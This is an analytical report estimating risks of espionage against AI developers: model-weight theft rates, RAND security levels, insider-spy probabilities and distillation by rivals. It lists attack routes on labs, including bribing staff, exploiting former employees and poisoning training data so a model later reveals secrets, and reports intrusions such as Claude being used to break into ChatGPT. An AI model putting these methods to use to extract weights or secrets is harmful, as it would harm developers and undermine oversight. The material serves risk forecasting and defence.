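A gap between two companies can narrow because the leader slows down. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) covers 164 publicly known attempts to steal secrets from American companies, with semiconductors the most frequent target. In 126 of them the secrets reached the intended recipient. The victims' revenue and research spending then fell by roughly 40 per cent within five years, compared with other companies in the same industry.

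A fall of that size is surprising, and thieves may have picked companies that were about to decline. The best evidence against this is that the targets of the 38 failed attempts did not decline afterwards. The difference between successful and failed thefts is statistically clear for revenue but not for research spending.

The recipients gained less than one would expect. American exports in the targeted sectors fell by about 60 per cent over ten years, while Chinese exports fell at first and then recovered, with no net gain. The Chinese result is less certain than the one for American companies, because Chinese exports rose in sectors where the theft had failed, which suggests that something besides theft affected them.

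Victims lost the most in industries that spent relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that each secret is worth less in faster-moving industries because technology there goes out of date quickly. The same is probably true of AI training methods.

If the leader slows down, its lead over the follower in 2030 will be smaller, but the follower won't match the best system of December 2026 any sooner. A forecaster who attributes the whole reduction to the follower's progress will overestimate the follower.

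### Why prosecutions undercount theft

Kao and Tadepalli warn that they can observe only espionage that someone detected and reported, so they miss many cases. The victim may never notice, or may keep quiet to protect its reputation. Prosecutors may lack evidence, or the victim may prefer to sue and settle, as TSMC did with SMIC. In 2011 the security company McAfee claimed that practically every large company with valuable secrets had suffered an intrusion or soon would. But McAfee sold protection against intrusions, and nobody can check its claim, so we can't use it to estimate how many cases are missing.

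Delays in discovering thefts distort recent figures most. Suppose thieves succeed ten times a year, and each theft has a 10 per cent chance of coming to light in each later year. After ten years, investigators will know of about 41 of the 100 thefts, including 18 of the 30 from the first three years but fewer than 6 of the 30 from the last three. A chart of known cases would show theft falling by more than two-thirds even though the true rate had not changed. The seven years before the first arrests in the CXMT case suggest that this is a realistic worry. A short record with no known theft of a frontier model's weights may be misleading for the same reason.

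The estimated rate of theft also depends heavily on which companies are compared. Kao and Tadepalli identified 108 victims that were publicly listed, later became listed, or belonged to listed companies, in a sample of 23,830 companies from the same and neighbouring industries. That is about one company in 220 over roughly three decades, a rate far too low for a leading AI developer. In more than half of the cases, the victim was among the three largest listed companies in its narrow industry, so a forecaster should divide the number of thefts from industry leaders by the number of leaders.

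Prosecutions can also give a misleading picture of who steals. People of Chinese descent made up 17 per cent of defendants under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2008 and 52 per cent from 2009 to 2015. More Chinese espionage may explain some of the rise, but the US government was also looking harder for it, and Kao and Tadepalli cite research that found systematic bias against ethnically Chinese defendants. China's share of all thefts may therefore differ from its 79 per cent share of their cases.

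### Why loss estimates are unreliable

News reports often give the cost of a theft in money. 유 (2026), in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야*, puts the damage to South Korea from the CXMT leak at tens of trillions of won, more than ten times what Samsung spent on the technology. A figure that large has to include sales that Korean companies lost or will lose to CXMT, so it depends on how much CXMT would have sold without the recipe, which nobody knows. Estimates of CXMT's actual share of the DRAM market also differ, from about 5 per cent in the same report to 10 per cent in Tom's Hardware.

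These figures also come from people with reason to choose high numbers, such as victims seeking damages and prosecutors seeking long sentences. When the US Justice Department charged UMC and Jinhua in 2018, it valued Micron's secrets at up to $8.75 billion. UMC's fine was less than 1 per cent of that. National totals are just as uncertain. Glitz and Meyersson's working paper cites annual losses of about $19 billion for the United States and €11.8 billion for Germany, and places both at the lower end of a wide range.

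Claimed losses are still somewhat useful for ranking cases. In Kao and Tadepalli's data, the fall in revenue occurred entirely among victims with above-median claims, so companies seem to know which of their secrets matter. But a victim's loss can be much larger than the thief's gain, and even an accurate dollar figure would not show how many months the theft saved the recipient.

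## Estimating the chance that model weights are stolen or leaked

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a thief took a frontier model's weights from its developer. Without cases to count, forecasters have to rely on security ratings, near misses and the time that has passed without a known theft. If about a third of thefts become public, the record so far is consistent with each laboratory having a yearly chance of theft anywhere from almost zero to nearly 50 per cent.

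### What RAND's security levels claim

Most public discussion of weight security uses a scale from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Each security level on the scale describes a system that should hold off one class and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers | What the level claims | Independent layers of defence |
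|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists, and untargeted mass attacks | Likely stops them | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Likely stops most attempts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Likely stops them | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on standard operations | Likely stops most operations | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | Could plausibly stop most operations | 8 |

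None of these claims is a yearly probability, which would also depend on the number of attempts. If a laboratory's defences stop 98 per cent of serious attempts and it faces ten a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

RAND lists 38 ways to obtain model weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff and breaking into buildings. Defending well against one does not make up for a weakness elsewhere. For example, a laboratory with a highly secure network can still lose its weights if someone leaves a copy on a less secure machine. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for state hackers, so a company that prepares only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

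The experts also scored how feasible each method is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company with level 1 security. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never reaches them. The scores therefore should not be read as chances of theft.

The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or photograph them from a screen. This gives defenders one advantage that Samsung and the Manhattan Project lacked. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying it out takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND includes such limits at SL4. Some of its experts thought they would be extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly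 disrupt legitimate work.

The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. If a laboratory moves from SL3 to SL4, a forecaster should lower the estimated risk of theft, but the experts give little guidance on by how much.

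### Where the laboratories stand

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters said it could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

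Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, since an outsider could miss undisclosed defences or weaknesses known only to staff. But Anthropic's own risk report from August is largely consistent with RAND's assessment on state hackers. In it, as Faisal recounts, Anthropic describes sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and says that no frontier developer meets the standard needed for its most capable models. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written earlier in 2026, also places frontier companies at roughly SL3.

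The laboratories have been strengthening their defences against spies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and divided its offices into areas with different access rules. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for threats from its own employees, and Meta keeps most of its staff out of the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. These measures mainly address human spies. The changes that would help most against state hackers could slow down the development of new models, so a company racing its rivals has a reason to put them off. Rosen lists three such changes, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*: isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access.

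Less is known about other developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some have promised to secure their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. On risk treatment, which includes controls against theft of models, the median score was 21 per cent. They warn that what companies do may differ from their written policies.

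The least secure laboratory matters most to the chance that anyone steals a frontier model. Suppose five laboratories have models of similar quality, four with a 3 per cent yearly chance of theft and one with a 20 per cent chance. The chance of at least one theft is then 29 per cent. If the four better-protected laboratories cut their risk to 1 per cent, the total falls only to 23 per cent. If the weakest laboratory instead cuts its risk to 3 per cent, the total falls to 14 per cent.

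### Leaks and near misses

According to RAND, at least one frontier model, and arguably a second, had permanently leaked by 2024. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within days someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had also leaked, through an employee of a customer with early access.

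In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so neither required a break-in. This is why RAND can count leaks while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have come to light in the year since. Leaks belong in a forecast of when a developer will lose control of a model, but not in a forecast of whether hackers can get weights out of a guarded data centre.

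Intruders have reached other systems at AI companies. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. The public learned of the breach the following year. In April 2026 an unauthorised group accessed Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* traces this to access that Anthropic had given a contractor. The group could use the model, but Anthropic said that nobody had stolen the weights. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that participants in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September.

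These incidents are good evidence that outsiders can get into the systems around a model. They are weaker evidence about whether outsiders can steal the weights, because the weights should sit behind further barriers and none of the intruders is known to have seriously tried to take them. The Mythos Preview incident also involved a contractor. If several laboratories use the same contractor, a single intrusion could expose all of them, so their risks would not be fully independent.

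### What a record of no thefts can tell a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster has followed five leading laboratories for three years and knows of no theft. That makes 15 laboratory-years, an illustrative figure, since the true number depends on which companies and years to include. No thefts in 15 laboratory-years does not mean that the rate is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, adds one imaginary year with a theft and one without:

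(0 + 1) ÷ (15 + 2) = 1/17, or about 6 per cent per laboratory-year

The rule also covers longer periods. After *n* laboratory-years without a theft, the chance of another *m* without one is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1 + *m*). For all five laboratories over the next year, that chance is 16/21, so the chance of at least one theft is 24 per cent.

Laplace's rule starts by treating every yearly chance of theft from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Other starting assumptions are just as defensible. A common one, the Jeffreys prior, gives 3 per cent on the same record. With so few events, the estimate also depends on what counts as a theft. Counting one leak in those 15 laboratory-years as a theft would raise the Laplace estimate to 2/17, or 12 per cent.

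An upper bound can be calculated without choosing a starting assumption. If thefts happen at a steady rate of *r* per laboratory-year, the chance of none in 15 laboratory-years is e^(−15*r*). That chance is 5 per cent when *r* is 0.20, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one theft by now. The 95 per cent upper bound is therefore 0.20 thefts per laboratory-year.

Both calculations assume that the forecaster would know about every theft. If the public hears of only a share *v* of them, the chance of a clean public record is e^(−15*vr*), and the upper bound becomes 0.20/*v*. The estimate from Laplace's starting assumption rises too:

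| Share of thefts public by now | Estimated chance per laboratory-year | 95 per cent upper bound (thefts per laboratory-year) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 6 per cent | 0.20 |
| 50 per cent | 12 per cent | 0.40 |
| 30 per cent | 19 per cent | 0.67 |
| 10 per cent | 37 per cent | 2.0 |

If 30 per cent of thefts become known, the bound of 0.67 thefts per laboratory-year means about a 49 per cent chance of at least one theft from a given laboratory in a year. Fifteen laboratory-years at that detection rate provide about as much evidence as four and a half in which every theft becomes known.

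The right value of *v* depends on the thief. Someone who posts weights online or demands a ransom for them makes the theft public almost at once, so the absence of known cases is decent evidence that such thefts are rare. A state that wants to use a model quietly has good reason to keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. For theft by states, 30 per cent may well be too high. Delay lowers *v* further because, as with chip secrets, the latest thefts have had the least time to become public.

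Governments may know more about thefts than the public does, as the FBI did about the spies at Los Alamos. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 AI leaders, officials and other experts to rank ways to improve AI security. The experts ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports among laboratories, industry and government second in importance. Such sharing would help officials estimate the rate of theft, but outside forecasters would not necessarily hear about a larger share of thefts.

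### Why the rate may be changing

The calculations above count a laboratory-year in 2023 the same as one in 2027, although a frontier model is now far more valuable. Faisal reports that the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a significant threat to cryptographic systems. An intelligence service that might previously have ignored an AI laboratory could now make it a top priority. The laboratory would then face the attackers that only RAND's SL5 is meant to stop.

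Forecasters can split the risk of state theft into the chance that a state makes a serious attempt and the chance that the attempt succeeds. As an invented example, a 30 per cent chance of an attempt each year and a 50 per cent chance of success give a yearly risk of 15 per cent. The split helps forecasters decide which estimate new evidence should change. News about codebreaking should raise the estimated chance of an attempt. If better security cut the chance of success to 10 per cent and the chance of an attempt stayed at 30 per cent, the yearly risk would fall to 3 per cent.

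Limited capacity is unlikely to stop the leading states from trying to steal weights. RAND describes the top cyber powers as able to carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, so attacking all five laboratories would take only a small part of their effort. A better reason to expect few attempts is that stolen weights lose value quickly. A Chinese laboratory that is only a few months behind would gain just those months, and would have to steal again to keep its advantage.

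Better AI also helps attackers. RAND defined its levels in 2024, before anyone could download a model like GLM-5.3 that builds complete exploits by itself. A criminal group with such a model may be able to do what RAND's experts thought only states could. If so, defences that met SL3 in 2024 would stop fewer attackers now. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so the net effect is uncertain.

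For a leading laboratory at about SL3, a reasonable starting estimate seems to be a 5 to 20 per cent chance each year that the weights of at least one of its frontier models are stolen. Laplace's rule gives roughly 5 per cent if every theft becomes public, and 20 per cent if 30 per cent of thefts do. A forecaster who doubts that states will attempt such a theft could reasonably go below 5 per cent.

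### What prediction markets and experts add

On Manifold's prediction market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…*, people bet play money on whether a large AI company will disclose a theft of weights. In May 2026, traders put the chance of such a disclosure before 2027 at 41 per cent. The market resolves yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses that it suffered a cyberattack after the market opened and that it believes the attackers stole the weights of at least one proprietary model.

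The market's probability is quite different from the chance of a theft. The market would resolve no if a theft stayed secret until 2028 or happened at xAI. An employee who walks out with a copy might not count as a cyberattack, and distillation does not count. But the theft of a small or obsolete model would resolve the market yes, even if the thief gained nothing useful.

A forecast for a question about disclosure can use the public record without correcting for secret thefts. By May the market had been open for about two and a half years without a qualifying disclosure, or 10 laboratory-years across the four companies. The remaining seven months of the year added 2.33 laboratory-years. Laplace's rule gives an 11/13.33 chance of no disclosure in those seven months, and about an 18 per cent chance of at least one.

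Two comments on the market, apparently from the same bot, explain bets against the price. The bot estimated a 25 per cent chance when the price was about 54 per cent, and 18 per cent when it was about 41 per cent. It pointed out that an attack has to succeed and reach the weights, not just code or documents, and that the company then has to admit it. It also cited the security forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, which puts a successful Chinese theft in early 2027.

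These lower figures look more sensible than the market's. A 41 per cent chance over 2.33 laboratory-years implies about 0.23 disclosed thefts per laboratory-year. At that rate, the four companies would already have disclosed about two thefts since the market opened, and the chance of none would have been about 10 per cent. The price makes sense only if traders thought the risk of theft had risen sharply, or that companies had become much more willing to admit one. The market was also small, and one bet of 78 units of play money moved the price by almost four percentage points.

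Surveys of experts do not yet provide a better estimate. RAND asked its experts which attacks were feasible, and Gekker and colleagues asked theirs what to work on first. Gekker's experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first, but people can give a risk top priority because it would be disastrous, even if they think it unlikely. Some of the Gekker paper's authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, a conflict of interest they disclose.

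A forecaster can turn a disclosure forecast into a theft forecast by dividing by the share of thefts that companies would disclose in time. An 18 per cent chance of a disclosed theft over 2.33 laboratory-years is about 0.08 disclosed thefts per laboratory-year. If companies disclose 30 per cent of thefts in time, the true rate is about 0.28, which means a 24 per cent chance of theft from a given laboratory in a year. If they disclose 60 per cent, the chance is 13 per cent.

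## Estimating what insiders and departing staff carry away

An employee can carry the techniques behind a frontier model out in memory, whereas stealing the model's weights requires moving terabytes of data past the company's defences. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the security supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, assumes that about 0.5 per cent of the staff with access to a leading US laboratory's best secrets are leaking them to China. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 such staff almost certainly has a spy. There is little evidence for the rate, however, and even a very good spy might save the recipient only a few months, because rivals soon learn many techniques anyway.

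### Why know-how is hard to hold

Dean treats the loss of one kilobyte of a laboratory's most important recent secrets in a month, about 170 words of English, as a serious leak. In the same forecast, a frontier model's weights take up about two terabytes, which is two billion times as much (Dean puts the ratio at only about a million). Limits on outgoing data could delay a thief of weights for weeks, but they can't stop someone from repeating 170 words in conversation.

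How easily an insight gets out depends on its size, how many people need it for their work, where they have written it down, and whether outsiders can infer it from the model's behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is simple enough to explain in a conversation. A complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many to memorise. An insider without files can therefore pass on ideas much more easily than working systems. CXMT, for example, apparently needed Samsung's written recipe as well as its former engineers.

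For the RAND study, 20 experts assessed how attackers could obtain insights, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They rated each method's feasibility for the same five classes of attacker as in RAND's earlier study of weights. That study supplied 38 of the 44 methods on the final list, and the other six are specific to insights:

- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation
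- exploiting former employees
- looking over someone's shoulder
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away

The experts were most worried about human intelligence, which includes bribery, blackmail and planting job candidates. They also thought some methods, including using exposed passwords and exploiting former employees, would work even for an amateur with $1,000, because these methods rely on mistakes by the defender. Most of the experts worked in security, and only one listed AI research as a field of expertise. Their answers are good evidence of how secrets get out, but the study does not estimate how much a rival would gain from those secrets.

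The main defence it describes is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets so that each person knows only a part. At the highest of its five security levels, nobody could access more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work on the secrets from home, and some staff might have to live on site. Such rules hinder AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different areas. The experts largely agreed that the strictest measures would improve security and slow research, but disagreed about whether the added security justified the slower research.

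### What the court record contains

The most complete case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes how Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents covered Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

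According to The Wire China (2026), Ding presented his company at an investment firm's event in Beijing in November 2023. The indictment says Google discovered the uploads only after it learned about this presentation in late December. That was 19 months after the first upload, close to the 23 months TSMC took to notice engineers photographing its files.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). A tally of economic espionage convictions that included Ding in the spring would therefore have had to drop him by the autumn. The theft convictions stood, and Ding received a prison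 sentence of a year minus a day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

There is no public sign that anyone built a supercomputer from Google's files. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The theft still went unnoticed for a year and a half, so a competent spy could presumably go undetected for longer.

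OpenAI caught its suspected insider much faster. On 30 September 2026, its staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined that the recorder had been there for about two days, according to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026). The company then put a camera in the room, which filmed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the television, according to the FBI complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

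Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations, and his trial will begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage. His lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not necessarily complete (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*). For now, forecasters should count the case as an alleged attempt to record conversations, with no known recipient or gain.

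AI companies also accuse one another of taking secrets. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied its files before taking a job at OpenAI, and the next month it sued OpenAI itself. Such a complaint is evidence of what a company suspects, but it does not establish that the rival received the secrets or that they improved its models.

### Hiring, publication and the lifetime of a secret

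Engineers who change employers may lawfully take their general skill and experience, but not files. Using a former employer's specific secret from memory can also break trade-secret law, though this is much harder to prove than copying. Some of the most useful knowledge falls near the boundary between general skill and a specific secret. The RAND experts noted that knowing what does not work is valuable, and a new recruit can steer a team away from a dead end without describing any secret project.

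Staff who lawfully change jobs may well spread more know-how between American laboratories than spies do. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 people who know its main techniques, a tenth of them leave each year, and a quarter of those join competitors. Then 25 people a year take its know-how to rivals, compared with five spies at Dean's rate. California, where several leading laboratories are based, generally does not let employers stop staff from joining a competitor. Fewer people probably move to Chinese laboratories, so spies could matter more there.

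A secret loses its value when something better replaces it or when rivals learn it for themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are an example with known dates. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, with an account of its methods, four months later. This is probably near the fast end of the range, because anyone using o1 could see what kind of model it was, whereas they could not detect a subtle training trick that way.

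Known examples also make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because outsiders can't tell how long a technique has been secret until it gets out. For comparison, the RAND study cites an average of 6.9 years between a hacking-tool developer finding an unknown software flaw and an outsider publicly disclosing it. AI techniques should usually spread faster than that, because the leading laboratories are all working on similar problems. A Chinese laboratory that trails by about seven months overall, despite having much less computing power, is also unlikely to be years behind in technique, although distillation may hide part of any such gap.

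The lifetime of secrets limits how much time a spy can save. By estimates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better algorithms roughly triple what a given amount of computing power can achieve each year, and developers also use about five times as much computing power to train frontier models. The two together amount to a 15-fold increase a year in effective computing power. A stolen insight that halves the computing power needed for training doubles the recipient's effective computing power once, which is worth about three months at that pace:

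12 × log 2 ÷ log 15 = 3.1 months

If the recipient would have found the technique on its own six months later, its lag will be three months shorter only during those six months.

The same method gives an upper limit on how much time a follower could save if a spy passed on every new technique immediately. If techniques normally take six months to reach the follower, the spy gives it half a year of algorithmic progress, a factor of √3, or about 1.7, which shortens its lag by 2.4 months. If techniques normally take two years, the factor is 9 and the saving is almost ten months. These figures assume that the follower's computing power grows as fast as the leader's. If it grows more slowly, the follower would save more time, because it would take longer to make the same progress by itself.

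### The insider calculation

Dean's 0.5 per cent applies to "privileged" staff, meaning people with authorised access to more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes of secrets from the past 30 days. One of them counts as compromised if actively leaking to the other side, whether as a spy or under coercion. As in the Los Alamos calculation, the chance that at least one of *n* people is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that any one person is compromised.

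Dean estimates that the leading US company had about 1,000 privileged staff in 2024 and would have about 2,000 through 2026. In the forecast, AI then takes over research and the company restricts access, which cuts the number to 200 during 2027 and about 100 by the end of that year.

| Share of privileged staff compromised | 1,000 staff | 200 staff | 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent, about the Los Alamos rate | 63 per cent | 18 per cent | 10 per cent |
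| 0.5 per cent, Dean's starting assumption | 99 per cent | 63 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 1 per cent, Dean's peak for 2026 | Over 99 per cent | 87 per cent | 63 per cent |

The answer is "probably" or "almost certainly" at every rate in the table for 1,000 staff, but for 100 staff the probability ranges from 10 to 63 per cent. The assumed rate therefore matters most for the small, closely guarded teams that Dean expects in 2027.

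Dean bases the 0.5 per cent on the Manhattan Project, calling it roughly consistent with the share of spies among the project's 1,000 most important people. That would require five spies in the top 1,000. Of the seven known spies in the American project, only Klaus Fuchs clearly belongs in that group, though Theodore Hall may too, so the share was 0.1 or 0.2 per cent. Among the 150 or so people who could make the bomb, it was at least 0.7 per cent. The historical record is therefore compatible with Dean's figure, but also with lower and higher ones.

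The lack of a proven case at an AI laboratory also does little to settle how many spies there are. Neither Ding's case nor Alfozan's has established that an employee was working for a foreign state. If a laboratory has five spies and each has a 10 per cent chance of public exposure each year, there is a 21 per cent chance (0.9¹⁵) that none is exposed in three years. Dean's peak, 1 per cent of 2,000 staff, would mean 20 spies at one company in 2026, and at the same exposure rate there is a 12 per cent chance that none is exposed in a year. The lack of a proven case is therefore a mild reason to prefer the lower rates.

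The formula also treats spies as independent, but they can cluster at technology companies, as they did in the Manhattan Project. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* alleges that two Twitter employees passed information about users to Saudi Arabia. A jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, in August 2022. If spies always came in pairs, a laboratory with 200 privileged staff and an average rate of 0.5 per cent would have a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one spy, instead of 63 per cent. But any laboratory with one spy would also have a second, so finding one would be a good reason to look for another.

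Cutting the number of privileged staff might help less than the table implies, because a company does not choose at random whom to keep. An intelligence service would rather recruit a leading researcher than a junior one, and leading researchers are the most likely to keep their access. If a laboratory's only spy is one of its best researchers, cutting privileged staff from 1,000 to 100 does not reduce the chance of having a spy. Better vetting during the cut would make it more effective.

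### From having a spy to losing something useful

Dean defines a compromised employee as one who has good access and is already leaking. To make a difference, the leak must also contain something the recipient did not know and reach engineers who can use it before it goes out of date. In the Manhattan Project, one or two of the seven spies did most of the damage. If one in five compromised employees leaks something that makes a real difference, Dean's 0.5 per cent becomes 0.1 per cent. The top row of the table then gives the chance of such a leak: 63 per cent with 1,000 staff, 18 per cent with 200 and 10 per cent with 100.

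These figures cover only people who deliberately leak to a rival power. They leave out other ways a laboratory can lose secrets, such as researchers saying too much at conferences, hackers reading internal messages and engineers taking jobs elsewhere. Dean suggests that in 2025 a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to obtain important insights.

If Dean is right that a spy has almost certainly been present since 2024, the measured lag of Chinese laboratories already reflects the benefit of spying. If a laboratory removed its last spy and techniques took six months to spread by other routes, the follower's lag would grow by at most 2.4 months.

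## Estimating what distillation transfers

Distillation requires no spy or break-in, since anyone with an account can collect a model's answers. It leaves better records than theft, because every prompt passes through the provider's systems. In 2026, Anthropic said four Chinese companies had breached its terms of use in more than 45 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nobody has measured how much time distillation saves Chinese developers, but a rough estimate is two to five months.

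### From a prompt to a trained student

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs. It collects thousands of bugs, sends each one to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the replies. It runs the proposed fixes and throws away those that fail, along with duplicates and refusals. It then trains its own model (the student) to predict the remaining replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers call this last step supervised fine-tuning.

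Distillation transfers much more when the teacher's replies include its reasoning than when they give only answers. A student model trained only on the answer "42" learns little about how to solve the next problem. Many American developers therefore hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

Outsiders also lack information that a model's owner has. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and distillation originally meant training the student on all these probabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that authorised distillers can use a teacher's probabilities and internal activity. If the teacher gives one word a 60 per cent chance and another 30 per cent, an outsider normally sees only the word it picked.

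*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, lists four uses for the teacher model: producing training data, supplying reasoning, cleaning data and grading the student's work. Grades can feed into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. But Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the student has to make those attempts itself, and that producing them takes most of the computing power. A follower without enough chips can't make up for the shortage by sending the teacher more prompts.

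### What students learn well and badly

Early attempts at imitation had poor results. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a paper presented in 2024, reports that a student model with 13 billion parameters barely improved when its training data grew from 25 million to 150 million tokens of a stronger model's output.

Results were much better once teachers could reason at length. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from its own reasoning model, R1, and released the resulting students in January 2025. Epoch AI compares their scores, in per cent, on competition mathematics (AIME and the easier MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

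| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept 86 per cent of its teacher's score on MATH, but on GPQA it did little better than the score of about 25 per cent expected from guessing. A small model seems to hold a method for solving equations more easily than a large store of scientific facts. OpenAI's "mini" models also often do worse than their larger versions on tasks that need a lot of recall. Forecasters can therefore expect distillation to pass on particular skills sooner than broad knowledge.

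These scores include whatever the Qwen models could already do. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) gives scores from before and after distillation, though with a much weaker teacher. A student trained on reasoning drawn from a pool of 10,000 prompts improved from 71.0 to 75.8 per cent on a set of 500 MATH problems and from 15.8 to 19.0 per cent on a coding test. It also improved from 2.2 to 13.3 per cent on the 2025 AIME, but that is only about three more correct answers out of 30.

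More data does not reliably produce a better student. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested four ways of training a student, using 100 to 10,000 queries. As the number of queries grew, the student's capability stayed level with one method, rose slightly with another and fell with the other two. Lambert notes that training on a particular teacher's output sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons researchers have to work out case by case. The number of exchanges in a campaign is therefore a poor guide to what the distiller gained, just as the number of documents East Germany stole was a poor guide to what it gained.

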